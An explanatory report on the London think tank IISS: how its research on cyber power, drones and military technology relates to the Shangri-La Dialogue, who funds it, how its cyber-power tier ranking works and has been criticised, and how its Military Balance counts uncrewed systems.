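# IISS research on cyber power and military technology, and its part in the Shangri-La Dialogue

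## How does IISS research reach the Shangri-La Dialogue?

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) is a think tank based in London that studies armed conflict, military power and international security. It is a registered charity with further offices in Washington, Manama, Singapore and Berlin. It publishes research and organises summits where governments talk to one another. The best known, the Shangri-La Dialogue (the Dialogue), has brought defence ministers, military commanders and experts to a hotel in Singapore almost every year since 2002. In the year to September 2024 the institute employed an average of 163 people, 50 of them in research programmes and 16 on the summits, according to the IISS's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the year ended 30 September 2024* (2024).

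Much of the research covers subjects that ministers also raise in Singapore: cyber power (a state's ability to use cyberspace to reach strategic goals and exert influence abroad), drones and other uncrewed systems, military artificial intelligence, and the defence industry. The same institute writes the studies and runs the summit, so the research plausibly informs the summit, though only some of the links are well documented.

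### The summit and its programme

The IISS (2024) counted 581 delegates at the 2024 summit, including 32 ministers and 25 chiefs of defence. They came from 50 national delegations and three international organisations, and more than half were officials or officers. The rest included analysts and business leaders. More than 300 journalists also attended. On the eve of the 2026 summit, Singapore's defence ministry said it expected 44 countries and 54 delegates of ministerial rank (MINDEF, *Singapore To Host 23rd Shangri-La Dialogue*, 2026).

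The weekend opens with a keynote address on Friday evening. Plenaries, in which ministers give speeches in the main hall and then take questions from the floor, fill most of Saturday and Sunday. Special sessions are smaller panels, held in parallel, on one subject each. There were six in 2024 and three in 2026. Much of the business happens outside these sessions. The IISS arranged 91 bilateral meetings in 2024 and understood that many more took place without its help.

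The institute draws up the programme, sends the invitations and insists that "it alone decides what activities to conduct". Governments nevertheless have a recognised way to influence the programme. Each January, the IISS convenes a preparatory Sherpa Meeting in Singapore, where senior defence officials and officers discuss the region's problems and, in the institute's words, "shape the agenda for the next Dialogue". Academics also attend, according to MINDEF's account of the January 2026 meeting, *Chan Chun Sing* (2026). Governments can also disrupt the programme at a late stage. The 2026 agenda included a plenary on China's partnerships in the region, which the organisers dropped on site.

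### A book written for the occasion

The publication most closely tied to the summit is the *Asia-Pacific Regional Security Assessment* (the Regional Security Assessment), which the IISS releases each year for the Dialogue. The series began in 2014, and the 2024 edition was the eleventh. The series editor is Evan Laksmana, the Shangri-La Dialogue Senior Fellow for Southeast Asian Security and Defence at the IISS's Singapore office. Eleven IISS experts wrote the six chapters of the 2026 edition.

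The stated purpose of the IISS's *Asia-Pacific Regional Security Assessment* has shifted a little. The publisher described the issues in the 2024 edition as "central to discussions at the event and beyond", and the 2025 edition carried much the same claim. The publisher's description of the 2026 edition is more modest and much easier to defend, promising only a book that "contextualises the broader debates" at the summit. Laksmana used similar language in a statement carried by the Malaysian news agency Bernama, saying the book would "seek to better inform and contextualise" the delegates' debates.

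The 2026 edition came out on Thursday 28 May (Abu Hassan, 2026, *Latest IISS APRSA Examines Challenges Facing Key Geopolitical Chokepoints*), and the Dialogue opened the next evening. By then the session titles were fixed and most of the speeches were presumably written. If the research shapes the programme, it must do so months earlier, through drafts or staff who work on both. The finished book can still affect what delegates ask and how journalists frame the weekend. The German broadcaster DW quoted it as the Dialogue's own annual security report (*Shangri-La conference*, 2026).

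The formal procedures are separate too. The Regional Security Assessment is one of the IISS's strategic dossiers, which are book-length studies of one subject, and a Research Board picks their topics, according to the publisher's page for *Strategic Dossiers*. The Sherpa Meeting has no stated role in that choice, though the people involved are likely to talk to each other in an institute of this size.

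### Other routes

*The Military Balance*, the IISS's yearly inventory of the world's armed forces, equipment and defence budgets, comes out in February, after the Sherpa Meeting and about three months before the Dialogue, so officials have time to use it. It covers more than 170 countries and is relevant to almost any session, so its effect on a particular session is hard to trace. The IISS publishes other strategic dossiers on different schedules. It presented its 2024 study of European defence capacity at a new summit in Prague that November, and scheduled a successor for late 2026.

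*Cyber Capabilities and National Power*, the institute's comparison of states' cyber power, appeared on 28 June 2021, about a year before the first Shangri-La Dialogue it could have informed. The IISS had cancelled the 2021 Dialogue, which would normally have been over by then anyway. The institute calls the 2022 meeting the 19th, which leaves no Dialogue in 2020 or 2021.

Smaller meetings may do more than the books to bring the research to the Dialogue. In 2023–24 the cyber programme ran a workshop for heads and deputy heads of cyber intelligence and for military cyber commanders from the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and like-minded countries. It ran another in Singapore, on advanced technology, for defence organisations from 17 countries. These are the sort of people who brief ministers before a summit, but it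 is not known whether they used IISS findings in those briefings.

The record shows IISS researchers speaking in the Dialogue's sessions. At a 2024 plenary Fenella McGerty, the institute's specialist in defence economics, asked the panel about collaboration between defence industries, and the Australian defence minister, Richard Marles, answered on how to balance joint ventures against competitive tendering. Nick Childs, who covers navies, then asked Marles whether AUKUS, the pact between Australia, Britain and the United States on submarines and military technology, might admit other countries. *Cooperative Maritime Security in the Asia-Pacific* (IISS, 2025), the transcript of a special session on maritime security that year, lists Laksmana first among the participants, ahead of the officials, which suggests that Laksmana chaired the session. Researchers can raise a subject with a minister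 by asking a question, but so can anyone else who is called on, including journalists and Chinese military officers.

### Do the chapters match the sessions?

If the book's issues were central to the discussions, its chapters should resemble the sessions. The table compares them. The 2026 row lists all the themed sessions, from the agenda reprinted in the Canon Institute for Global Studies' *IISS Shangri-La Dialogue 23rd Asia Security Summit, Singapore* (2026); the 2024 and 2025 rows list only some. Some entries are subjects rather than exact titles.

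| Year | Chapters of the Regional Security Assessment | Sessions at the Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Combined military exercises; managing Asia-Pacific crises; India as a security partner; diplomacy over Myanmar; China's disinformation campaigns; air-to-air combat | *Plenaries:* United States' strategic partnerships; crisis management amid rising competition; cooperative security. *Special sessions:* deterrence and reassurance; small-state security; Myanmar; maritime law enforcement; AI and future warfare; humanitarian operations |
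| 2025 | Defence-industrial partnerships; Trump and international security; ties between China, North Korea and Russia; subsea warfare; military cyber maturity; Southeast Asia's drones | *Plenaries:* managing proliferation risks; enhancing security cooperation. *Special session:* cooperative maritime security. *Also on the agenda:* cyber security, space, supply chains |
| 2026 | Military doctrines; land-force modernisation; quantum-security cooperation; nuclear-modernisation risks; Indian Ocean choke points; Thailand and the Myanmar conflict | *Plenaries:* United States' strategy for peace; Asia's shifting strategic landscapes; maritime security disorder; cross-regional threats; China's partnerships (cancelled); regional tensions; evolving partnerships. *Special sessions:* threats to strategic stability; littoral security; defence-industrial resilience |

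Chapters and sessions matched most closely in 2024, when crisis management and Myanmar each had both. The chapters on disinformation and air combat were only loosely related to the special session on future warfare, and military exercises and India's partnerships had chapters but no special session of their own. Maritime law enforcement had no chapter, but that year it got its own special session for the first time, with the heads of four countries' coast guards and maritime agencies.

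*Shangri-La Dialogue focuses on Asia-Pacific security*, from Vietnam's state radio, VOV, outlines a 2025 agenda that includes a counterpart to the cyber chapter and a topic, supply chains, loosely related to the chapter on defence industry. But no chapter corresponded to the third plenary, which the video agency Viory listed as "Managing Proliferation Risks in the Asia-Pacific". The sixth plenary, on security cooperation, had a title broad enough to cover almost any subject. MINDEF's *Southeast Asia's Engagement of the US, China and Others a Geostrategic Necessity* (2025) shows that the defence ministers of Singapore, Papua New Guinea and Sweden shared that session. The maritime special session brought together coast guard commanders and defence officials to discuss cooperation, whereas the book's chapter is on subsea warfare.

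Two of the six chapters in 2026 clearly match a session at the Dialogue. The chapter on nuclear modernisation matches the session on strategic stability, and the one on Indian Ocean choke points matches the plenary on maritime disorder. The other four, on doctrine, land forces, quantum technology and Thailand's role in Myanmar, have no clear match.

A matching title is weaker evidence than it looks, whatever caused the match. The 2024 chapter on crises was about crisis management between the United States and China. According to the IISS's own summary, that subject hardly came up at the plenary with nearly the same name. Timor-Leste's president spoke about the environment, the South China Sea and Gaza, France's minister about the Paris Olympics and narrow nationalism, and South Korea's about North Korea. Ministers arrive with speeches about their own countries' concerns, and the session title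 has little effect on what they say.

Chapters and sessions may cover the same topics because both follow the news. Days before the 2026 summit, the Reuters article *Global tensions set to stalk Singapore's flagship defence summit* (Kok and Torode, 2026) predicted that war in Iran, strained American commitments in Asia and tension over Taiwan would dominate it. With the Strait of Hormuz in the headlines, sea lanes would have been on the programme even without IISS research. Both may also follow requests from governments, which the Sherpa Meeting exists partly to hear. After the 2025 summit, two IISS analysts, Meia and Veerle Nouwens, discussed the topics countries had kept returning to on a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS, *Key Takeaways from the 2025 Shangri-La Dialogue* (2025). These included cross-regional security and hybrid threats, meaning hostile acts short of open war.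 "Cross-regional security threats" became a plenary in 2026, and the delegates' interests seem to explain that choice at least as well as a book does.

The order of events also does not show whether the research shapes the Dialogue's programme or the programme shapes the research, because there are examples of each coming first. The book had a chapter on defence-industrial partnerships in 2025, and the Dialogue held a special session on defence-industrial resilience in 2026. But the Dialogue held its plenary on proliferation in 2025, and the book's chapter on nuclear modernisation came in 2026. A planning paper that cites a draft chapter, or a minister who quotes a finding from the podium, would be better evidence.

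### Who pays

The link between the research and the summit is much clearer in the accounts. In 2023–24 the IISS spent £7.4 million on its dialogues, conferences and lectures and took in £10.4 million from them, including £5.9 million from the Shangri-La Dialogue. Its research programmes cost £12.3 million and brought in £7.1 million. The surplus from the events, together with donations and other income, in effect helps to pay for the research.

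Most of the money comes from governments. They supplied £8.2 million of the £10.4 million for summits and lectures, and £5.8 million of the £7.1 million for research. Japan's government also endowed a research post on nuclear arms control at the Singapore office, for which the accounts list a gift of £6.0 million. The Charity Commission's *Financial history The International Institute for Strategic Studies* lists just £1.3 million in government grants for the same year, most likely because the public register counts only British public money. In a profile hosted by ICCT, a counter-terrorism centre in The Hague, the institute names "host-nation support for conferences" and corporate sponsorship among its sources of revenue.

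Company money is the smaller part, at most £2.3 million across all the summits and lectures in 2023–24, but it comes from firms with a direct interest in the subject matter. The IISS's report on the 2024 Dialogue lists Airbus, BAE Systems, Boeing, Lockheed Martin, RTX and Saab as lead sponsors. The other sponsors include Google, Amazon Web Services, the drone maker Anduril and Palantir, an American company that sells data and AI software to armed forces. In *No more 'freeloading', China's delegation, war in an AI age* (2026), the Singapore news site Mothership named Palantir as a sponsor in 2024 and 2025 and the German military AI firm Helsing as one in 2026. The IISS report confirms Palantir's sponsorship in 2024, but Mothership is the only source for the other two claims. Sponsors get some access in return. The 2026 programme included an invitation-only lunch for them while ministers met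 at a separate round table.

The sharpest dispute over the institute's independence concerns its other big summit, the Manama Dialogue in Bahrain. In 2016 the *Guardian*, working with the campaign group Bahrain Watch, cited leaked documents in reporting that the IISS had secretly received £25 million from Bahrain's royal family. A writer in Middle East Eye asked that week whether the institute was as independent as it claimed, but acknowledged that nobody they had spoken to disputed the quality of its research. The accounts for 2023–24 still show a £3.5 million donation for the Middle East office and related research, and the note on donations does not name the donor.

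The IISS responds to such worries by saying that it "owes no allegiance to any government", publishing a policy on financial transparency, and giving its trustees the final say over donors. These measures are compatible with honest work, but they can't show that funding has no effect. The more realistic concern is probably which subjects the institute studies and who can attend its events, since rivals could easily catch a falsified figure in *The Military Balance*. *The IISS The Myth and Ethics of Think Tank Independence*, by Bahrain Watch researchers in Jadaliyya, gives an example involving attendance. In October 2015, on the morning of a workshop in Manama, airport officials turned away a Yemeni participant, who then phoned a colleague to warn that people were going round the hotels looking for him.

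## How does the IISS measure cyber power, and has its ranking held up?

In February 2019 the IISS announced in its journal, *Survival*, that it would develop a way to assess states' cyber capabilities and what they add to national power. The aim, according to Journals of India's *Report on cyber capability by International Institute for Strategic Studies* (2021), was to help governments see which capabilities make the greatest difference. By May 2020 the institute had completed thirteen country studies. Greg Austin, an IISS senior fellow, was already describing American cyber power as "miles ahead" of any other country's, in an interview that Strategic Study India (2020) reposted.

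The IISS's *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021) covers 15 states. They include four members of the Five Eyes (all but New Zealand), three of the group's allies (France, Israel and Japan), and four states that the Five Eyes and their allies regard as cyber threats (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea). The other four, India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam, represent countries at an earlier stage of developing cyber power. The subtitle, *A Net Assessment*, refers to an overall comparison of rivals' strengths and weaknesses that rests largely on judgement.

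### Seven categories, three tiers

Every country goes through the same seven categories. In practice they cover roughly the following:

- Strategy and doctrine: what the government and armed forces want to do in cyberspace, and how much money they commit to it.
- Governance, command and control: who sets policy, and who can order an operation.
- Core cyber-intelligence capability: how well the state's agencies gather information from networks, trace attackers and share what they find.
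- Cyber empowerment and dependence: how much the economy and armed forces gain from digital technology, and how far they rely on foreigners to supply it.
- Cyber security and resilience: how well the country protects its networks and recovers from attacks.
- Global leadership in cyberspace affairs: how much influence the state has over international rules, and how it works with allies.
- Offensive cyber capability: what the state can disrupt or damage through networks, and whether it has done so.

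The IISS analysts give a written verdict on each category, without a numerical score. A year earlier, Harvard's Belfer Center had scored 30 countries on 32 indicators of intent and 27 of capability, in an index that *Ranking National Cyber Power* (Schneier, 2020) reproduced in part. The IISS sorts its written verdicts with a short rule.

| Tier | What a state needs | States |
|---|---|---|
| One | World-leading strengths in all seven categories | United States |
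| Two | World-leading strengths in some categories | Australia, Canada, China, France, Israel, Russia, United Kingdom |
| Three | Strengths or potential strengths in some categories, but significant weaknesses in others | India, Indonesia, Iran, Japan, Malaysia, North Korea, Vietnam |

The bar for the first tier is clear because a state must be world-leading in every category. The line between the second and third tiers is much less clear, because a state can lead the world in one category and be seriously weak in another. China, for example, is in the second tier even though the analysts called its core cyber defences weak, as Breaking Defense's *US 'Retains Clear Superiority' In Cyber; China Rising* (2021) reported. Australia is there too, despite starting from what they called a "low base". The analysts do not rank states within a tier, so China and Canada look like equals, although they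 single out China as the state most likely to join the United States in the first tier.

### The United Kingdom as a worked example

The IISS's *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* relies heavily on judgement, as its chapter on Britain shows. On strategy, the analysts note that Britain has had a national cyber-security strategy since 2009 and that the 2016–21 plan doubled investment to £1.9 billion at a time of austerity. On governance, they are most impressed by the National Cyber Force and know of nothing like it elsewhere. The force, which the government acknowledged in December 2020, puts staff from GCHQ (the signals-intelligence agency), the defence ministry, the Secret Intelligence Service and the defence research laboratory under one commander.

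The evidence on intelligence is thinner and older. The analysts point to Britain's record of detecting and disrupting attacks, and think it "safe to assume" that GCHQ still has world-leading cryptographic skills. That assumption draws on the documents that Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, leaked in 2013.

The category of empowerment and dependence has the most figures. Britain's digital economy made up just over 55% of GDP in 2018, second only to the American share of 59%, and about 6,000 British companies worked on or with AI. But a government inquiry in 2020 found a shortage of cyber skills at every level, and much of the country's telecoms equipment comes from abroad. The Chinese company Huawei supplied 5% of the mobile operator O2's equipment and more than 30% of Vodafone's. The government has since ordered operators to remove all Huawei equipment from their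 networks by 2027.

Britain does well on security. It came first among 175 countries in a 2018 index from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The study relies on this ranking even though it set out to avoid indices. Britain's share of the world's phishing attacks fell from 5.3% to 2.2% between 2016 and 2018, after the new National Cyber Security Centre started working with internet providers to block malicious traffic. But almost half of businesses reported a breach in the 12 months before a 2020 survey, at an average cost of £3,230.

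The analysts credit Britain with global leadership in helping more than 80 countries improve their cyber security. Britain also worked with the Netherlands to secure EU sanctions on hackers in 2019, though leaving the EU may have weakened its ability to act this way. The analysts admit that there is little evidence on offence, but by 2018 Britain was one of only three countries to have acknowledged using offensive cyber capabilities. The analysts broadly accept its claim to be a world leader alongside the United States.

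Britain falls short of the first tier mostly because of scale. It has too few specialists, can't invest as much as the United States or China, and lacks the industry to build and export the equipment that future networks will run on.

### Why Japan landed in the third tier

Japan's digital economy ranked third in the same comparison, at 46% of GDP, and its technology industry is world-class, yet Japan shares a tier with North Korea. In *Is Japan Ready for the Growing Cyber Threat?*, the cyber-defence specialist Toshio Nawa went through the IISS findings category by category, and Japan did well only in diplomacy. In Nawa's reading, Japan's strategies lacked substance, its command structure coordinated poorly, and its armed forces made limited use of the country's superior technology. Underfunding and the constitution held back intelligence work, and the constitution also made offensive capabilities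 hard to develop. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2021), likewise described Japan's policy as exclusively defensive, with unclear legal limits on peacetime operations abroad.

So Japan's wealth counted mainly in one category, while its legal constraints counted in at least two. Nawa thought the Japanese media had fixated on the words "lowest tier" and missed the real message, that Japan had significant weaknesses in particular areas of security and defence. Nawa proposed a national cyber-security agency so that somebody would clearly be in charge. Nawa noted that the IISS had received the worst possible rating for funding transparency in 2018 and warned that its research might be biased, but still accepted its diagnosis.

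The Belfer index, which uses a different method from the IISS, ranked Japan ninth in 2020, ahead of Australia and Israel, which the IISS places a tier above Japan. By 2022 Japan had dropped to sixteenth, according to CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*, which brought the Belfer result closer to the IISS's. Asia Times reported that Japan later merged the cyber departments of its three armed services into one unit of 540 people with limited offensive capabilities. Information security remains a problem despite that reform. In *Japan's Information Security*, Hughes and Ogi (2026) warn that Japan's plans to upgrade its forces and work more closely with the United States may fail unless it protects information better.

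The IISS placed Japan in its third tier but considered it the state there best placed to rise, because the analysts thought that strength in the core information and communications industries was the most decisive factor in moving up a tier. *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021), a blog post in Japanese by the security firm CYFIRMA, says it is hard to tell whether this was praise or an insult.

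### How long will the American lead last?

The analysts' view of industry also underlies their best-known forecast, that the United States would probably stay ahead of China until at least 2030. Austin told the South China Morning Post, in *US remains the world's dominant power in cyberspace*, that the main reason was the gap between the two digital economies. China still depended on foreign companies for core internet technology. To catch up, it would have to link universities, industry and government on the American scale and "radically improve" education in cyber-related subjects. After that, it would have to show that it could work in alliance with other capable states. This may be the hardest part, since the American advantage includes decades of shared intelligence.

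News outlets turned this into several different forecasts. Free Malaysia Today's *China's cyber power at least 10 years behind the US* (2021) is typical of the headlines. But the IISS forecast that the US lead would last ten years, which could be true even if China were only eighteen months behind throughout the decade. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2021) called the study "a feel-good document" for Americans, yet took it as a warning that China could catch up within ten years. Breaking Defense said the study concluded that China would become a highly capable peer competitor over the next decade.

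The forecast is more likely to hold than it sounds because of the tier rule. China could overtake the United States in espionage and offensive operations, and weak defences at home would still be enough to keep it in the second tier. The tiers therefore don't measure which country would do more damage in a crisis.

### Objections to the ranking

*The West Should Not Be Complacent About China's Cyber Capabilities* (Nick Beecroft, 2021), published by the Carnegie Endowment within about a week of the IISS study's release, makes two main points. The first is that what a state achieves with a capability matters more than having it. The second is that China has different priorities. Its leaders care about controlling information, at home and abroad, and prefer to stay below the threshold of open confrontation. Much of what its hackers steal may only become useful years later, so a snapshot of capabilities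 will miss most of its value. Beecroft's examples include the 2015 theft of sensitive data on millions of people connected to the US government.

This criticism fits the headlines better than the study, which credited China with the world's most extensive system of digital surveillance and censorship, and with large-scale espionage abroad. It is also hard to test, because Beecroft expected the effects of Chinese cyber power to emerge only over "at least the next decade". No assessment made in 2021, even a more alarming one, could have captured them.

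Emilio Iasiello, a longtime cyber-intelligence analyst, objected to ranking countries in tiers in OODA Loop's *Don't Rely on Tiered Rankings to Measure Cyber Power*. Iasiello argued that the IISS did not set out its assumptions clearly, so readers could not tell which kinds of evidence carried most weight. A strategy document does not make a country safer, and the United States has suffered some of the most notable attacks on record despite being the only country in the top tier. Iasiello would measure cyber power by the damage that state-attributed attacks cause, while conceding that this captures only the operations that become known.

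That concession is a serious problem for the alternative, because a spy agency that stayed undetected inside a rival's network for years would score nothing, while a conspicuous ransomware gang with state backing would score highly. Still, the IISS tiers underrate the harm that unsophisticated attacks can do. The IISS analysts called North Korea's techniques relatively basic and judged that Iran lacked the talent and infrastructure for sophisticated attacks. Both judgements can be right even if the two countries do a great deal of harm. In-Bum Chun, a retired South Korean general, calls North Korea a "cyber power", and CSIS notes that North Korean hackers' most visible activity in Japan has been stealing cryptocurrency.

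The IISS was less certain than its three-tier ranking suggests. Its analysts wrote that "all countries are still in the early stages" of understanding what cyberspace means for strategy, as quoted in AFP's *Authorities lag against fast-evolving cyberspace threats* (2021). They also acknowledged that the United States faces tighter legal and political limits than its adversaries.

*India as a Muddling Cyber-Power* (Nachiappan and Rajeev, 2021), a brief from the National University of Singapore, contrasts India's vigilant private sector with its fragmented government. The brief explains India's placement in the IISS ranking more than it disputes it. The IISS had also found that reform was slow and incremental, and it described India's offensive capabilities as "Pakistan-focused" and "regionally effective" (quoted in Drishti IAS, *Cyber Capabilities and National Power Report*, 2021). As with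 Japan, a large digital industry was not enough for a higher placement, but the IISS thought India would rise if it made better use of that industry.

The critics said less about the weight the study gave to membership of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The four members it covered all reached the top two tiers, and the analysts attributed part of Australia's strength to its 70 years in the alliance. Shared intelligence is an asset, so this weight may well be justified. But outsiders can't inspect that intelligence, and the Snowden leaks revealed far more about these countries' agencies than outsiders know about most others.

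### What the IISS did next

A second volume, published in 2023, applied the same method to Brazil, Estonia, Germany, the Netherlands, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. None reached the first tier, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *The impact of cyber ops in the war against Ukraine*. Germany and the Netherlands came out strongest, and their partnerships made up for gaps in intelligence and offence. Turkey had no world-leading strengths, so under the rule it does not reach the second tier either. Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa faced few external threats and prioritised digitising their economies.

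The analysts considered Singapore's and Estonia's security and resilience exemplary but would not call either country a world leader, because both had modest intelligence capabilities and lacked home-grown technology industries and enough people. That judgment makes sense if cyber power means influence abroad, but the ranking measures the wrong thing for a small state whose main concern is keeping its hospitals and banks running.

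The IISS describes these assessments as a snapshot, and parts of the first volume are now out of date. In April 2024 China disbanded the Strategic Support Force, which had included its cyber troops, and created a separate Cyberspace Force directly under the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body. Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025) describes the change. Any 2021 account of Chinese command and control therefore needs rewriting, though the reorganisation alone doesn't show that China has become more capable.

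*The Military Balance* takes a narrower approach. Its 2020 edition set out a list of "enablers" and "indicators" for comparing military cyber forces. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Offence and defence of major cyber powers* uses this list as a teaching framework. *Military Cyber Capabilities* explains that the method mainly covers active-duty units and cyber power that the armed forces own. The IISS chose the indicators partly based on what information it could get, and adds short written summaries for context. It accepts that a full account of national cyber power must include civilian agencies. Britain's National Cyber Force, for example, mixes soldiers with intelligence officers, so a count of purely military units would miss much of it.

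The Cyber Power Matrix, which the IISS released in a test version in October 2024 and planned to launch fully in 2025, is an interactive database of state activity since 2001, arranged by three layers of cyberspace: physical, logical and virtual. Virpratap Vikram Singh, a research fellow on the project, told Naicker (2024), in *Redefining state influence in cyberspace*, that the platform would be updated regularly, which partly answers the complaint about snapshots. Recording activity also brings the IISS closer to Iasiello's preference for observed operations, but it shares the weakness of that approach. Singh noted that countries now report more incidents, partly because regulations have changed, so a rising count may reflect better reporting as much as more hacking.

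In 2025 the IISS again examined armed forces in "Growing Pains", the Regional Security Assessment's chapter on military cyber maturity and risks in the Asia-Pacific.

### Does the method still measure the right things?

It is too early to judge the IISS's forecast that the United States will lead in cyber power until at least 2030. The weakest point of its method is probably the weight it gives to state agencies and to the skilled people a country can train for itself.

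A shortage of skilled people was one of Britain's main weaknesses in 2021, and a lack of talent was one reason the analysts gave for Iran's low placement. But governments can buy some of what they lack. Writing for OODA Loop, Iasiello pointed to companies such as the now defunct Hacking Team, which sold offensive tools to states, and to ransomware, which criminals used first and governments can buy. The IISS partly agreed in the second volume of its study, judging that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were rich enough to be well placed to buy cyber services from abroad, as Asia Pacific Defence Reporter noted. The size of a state's own workforce is a weaker measure of its cyber power if it can buy much of the skill it needs.

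This doesn't necessarily change the order of the tiers. Bought tools probably do more to help weaker states cause trouble than to threaten the American lead, which Austin attributes to the digital economy. But a fuller assessment would need to cover what a government can buy, whether its suppliers could cut it off, and how quickly its companies can repair the flaws that such tools exploit. These points fit within the existing categories, mostly under dependence and resilience. Intelligence agencies and clear lines of command still matter, because someone has to choose the target, interpret the stolen files and decide whether an operation is worth the risk of retaliation.

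## What does the IISS count and conclude about uncrewed systems?

Drones ought to be easier to count than cyber power, because they are physical objects. *The Military Balance*, which the IISS has published since 1959, covers large drones well but struggles with the small, cheap ones used in large numbers over Ukraine. For those, the institute's more useful work is a March 2026 strategic dossier, *UAVs: ISR, Deterrence and War*, which draws on interviews and battlefield reporting. UAV stands for uninhabited aerial vehicle, the IISS's term for a drone, and ISR for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.

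### What *The Military Balance* lists

The IISS's *The Military Balance 2024* (2024) sorts uncrewed aircraft and vessels into three groups.

| Group | What belongs in it | How the IISS divides it |
|---|---|---|
| Uninhabited aerial vehicles | Remotely piloted or controlled aircraft | By role, and by weight: light (20–150 kg), medium (150–600 kg), heavy (over 600 kg) |
| Loitering and direct-attack munitions | Air vehicles with a built-in warhead | By whether they circle in search of a target or fly straight to it |
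| Uninhabited maritime vehicles | Surface and underwater craft | By role: attack, maritime security, data gathering, mine warfare, utility |

The maritime group was new that year. The editor's introduction to *The Military Balance 2024* attributes the addition to Ukraine, whose inexpensive sea drones had attacked Russia's Black Sea Fleet and made other navies more interested in having their own.

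The lightest weight class for aircraft starts at 20 kilograms. An FPV drone, which its operator flies using the view from its camera, usually weighs far less, so it has no class. The IISS doesn't list rifles or grenades either, because they are so widespread and easy to copy "that listing them would be impractical". The editors give that reason only for light weapons, but it applies equally to FPV drones.

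IISS publications use different terms for weapons in the second group. The Shahed 136, the Iranian design that Russia builds and fires at Ukraine, carries its own warhead and does not return, so under these definitions it is a munition. In an earlier IISS paper, *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy*, Barrie, Ebert and colleagues (2021) also preferred "direct-attack munition", because designers normally intend a UAV to return. The 2026 dossier calls the same weapon a one-way attack UAV. Anyone adding up drones across IISS publications has to check whether each one counts the Shahed as a UAV or a munition.

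The IISS asks governments to cooperate in compiling its figures and says that many do. Where it lacks a firm figure, it gives an estimate marked with a Greek epsilon. A plus sign means "at least". The 2024 edition describes forces as they stood in November 2023, leaves stored equipment out of the main totals, and counts missile launchers, not missiles. Analysts may also revise a figure between editions after reassessing old evidence, so an increase does not always mean that a country bought more equipment.

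For example, Uzbekistan's entry lists its UAVs as "CISR 4+: Heavy Wing Loong; Medium 4+ Bayraktar TB2". CISR means that the aircraft can both watch and strike. Uzbekistan therefore has at least four Turkish TB2s, plus some Chinese Wing Loongs that the IISS could not count and left out of the total. The entry is much more exact about tanks, listing 70 T-72s, 100 T-64s and 170 T-62s, for a total of 340. The text above the lists mentions a Russian company's 2023 deal to make agricultural drones in Uzbekistan, which raised worries about military use and sanctions evasion. The inventory does not include these drones, though they may matter more than a fifth TB2 would.

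### What the count leaves out

Ukraine's army received 800,000 drones from producers in 2023, and the target for 2025 was 5 million, according to Chigot and Langlois-Berthelot in *How experience in Ukraine is redefining military balances*. Meeting that target would have required building nearly 14,000 a day. *The Military Balance* closes its figures in November and appears in February. At that rate, Ukraine would have made more than a million drones in those three months and used up a great many. Because drones are used up so quickly, a stock figure means little. The production rate and the number of trained operators would be more informative.

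The problem is smaller for larger drones. According to the dossier, FPV models go out of date quickly, whereas makers can keep upgrading a large one-way attack UAV, much as they would a conventional aircraft. An annual inventory therefore still works for the TB2 and could probably be adapted for the Shahed.

Even a perfect count does not show how skilfully a force uses its drones. Barrie and colleagues examined the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which Azerbaijan had at least 22 UAVs destroyed and four captured, while Armenia lost only six. Azerbaijan won the war, and lost more UAVs because it flew more. It did so because its forces had trained with Turkey, planned their campaign around drones and used them in the opening days to destroy Armenia's air defences. Armenia also owned some loitering munitions, but the analysts could not establish whether it had tried to use them.

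The IISS has lately counted events as well as equipment. In July 2026 it published a study of drone flights over Europe, summarised in Small Wars Journal's *The Shadow Fleet's Sky War* (2026). Charlie Edwards, Rex Fox O'Loughlin and Louis Bearn compiled 144 incidents from a conflict database and open reporting. They argue that Russia ran a deniable reconnaissance campaign between August 2024 and February 2026, launching and recovering drones from its shadow fleet, the loosely regulated ships it uses to evade sanctions. Counting incidents reveals activity that no equipment inventory would show. But people report more drones once they start looking for them, and a deniable campaign is designed to be hard to trace to a particular ship.

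### The 2026 edition

Defence24's *Global military balance in 2026* sets out the main judgements on drones in the IISS's *The Military Balance* (2026), which concern the war in Ukraine. The analysts think Russia has kept up in drone innovation. It has created a separate branch for uncrewed systems and taken a leading role in UAVs that trail a fibre-optic cable, which leaves no radio signal to jam. It has also struck drone factories deep inside Ukraine. New Ukrainian interceptor UAVs, which hunt other drones, have offset some of this.

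The analysts don't expect drones to make up for a shortage of soldiers. They call manpower Ukraine's "principal constraint" and say the shortage has left parts of the front open to small groups of Russian infantry. A year earlier, the head of the IISS, Bastian Giegerich, said that Ukraine's lack of "combat mass" had pushed it towards fast innovation and long-range drone strikes, as Breaking Defense's *Russia overtakes all of Europe on defense spending in key metric* (2025) reported.

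The verdict on Russia may already need revising. By late spring 2026 the Kyiv Independent was reporting a significant shift in Ukraine's favour. It said Ukrainian drone programmes "at every level" were beginning to outperform Russia's, and that one of the largest air raids of the war had just been launched. The newspaper is Ukrainian and was quoting Ukraine's own drone commander, so it is not a neutral source. Still, the lead has changed hands before, and a yearbook is current only to the date its editors closed the text.

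### Jamming, and the industries behind it

The dossier gives much more detail on how the drones work. Its Ukraine chapter, the IISS's *The Uninhabited War in Ukraine*, calls UAVs the largest single source of casualties. The Week's *Death from above* puts their share at up to 80% on both sides.

Because drones do so much damage, both armies work hard to cut them off from their signals. A drone typically depends on satellite navigation to determine its position and a radio link to receive commands and send back video. Near the front line, satellite navigation is often useless. Even the first version of the Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb sent to Ukraine, a Western guided bomb that relied on GPS, proved largely ineffective there.

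The Shahed illustrates the contest over navigation. Russia's early models carried a four-element Iranian antenna that detects the direction of an interfering signal and filters it out. Russia later replaced it with its own four-element version. Ukraine made some progress against these antennas, and reports followed of Shaheds losing their way or turning back into Russia. Russia then began fitting 16-element Chinese antennas. Both sides are also working on drones that navigate by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground, though changes in the terrain and low flight still cause navigation errors.

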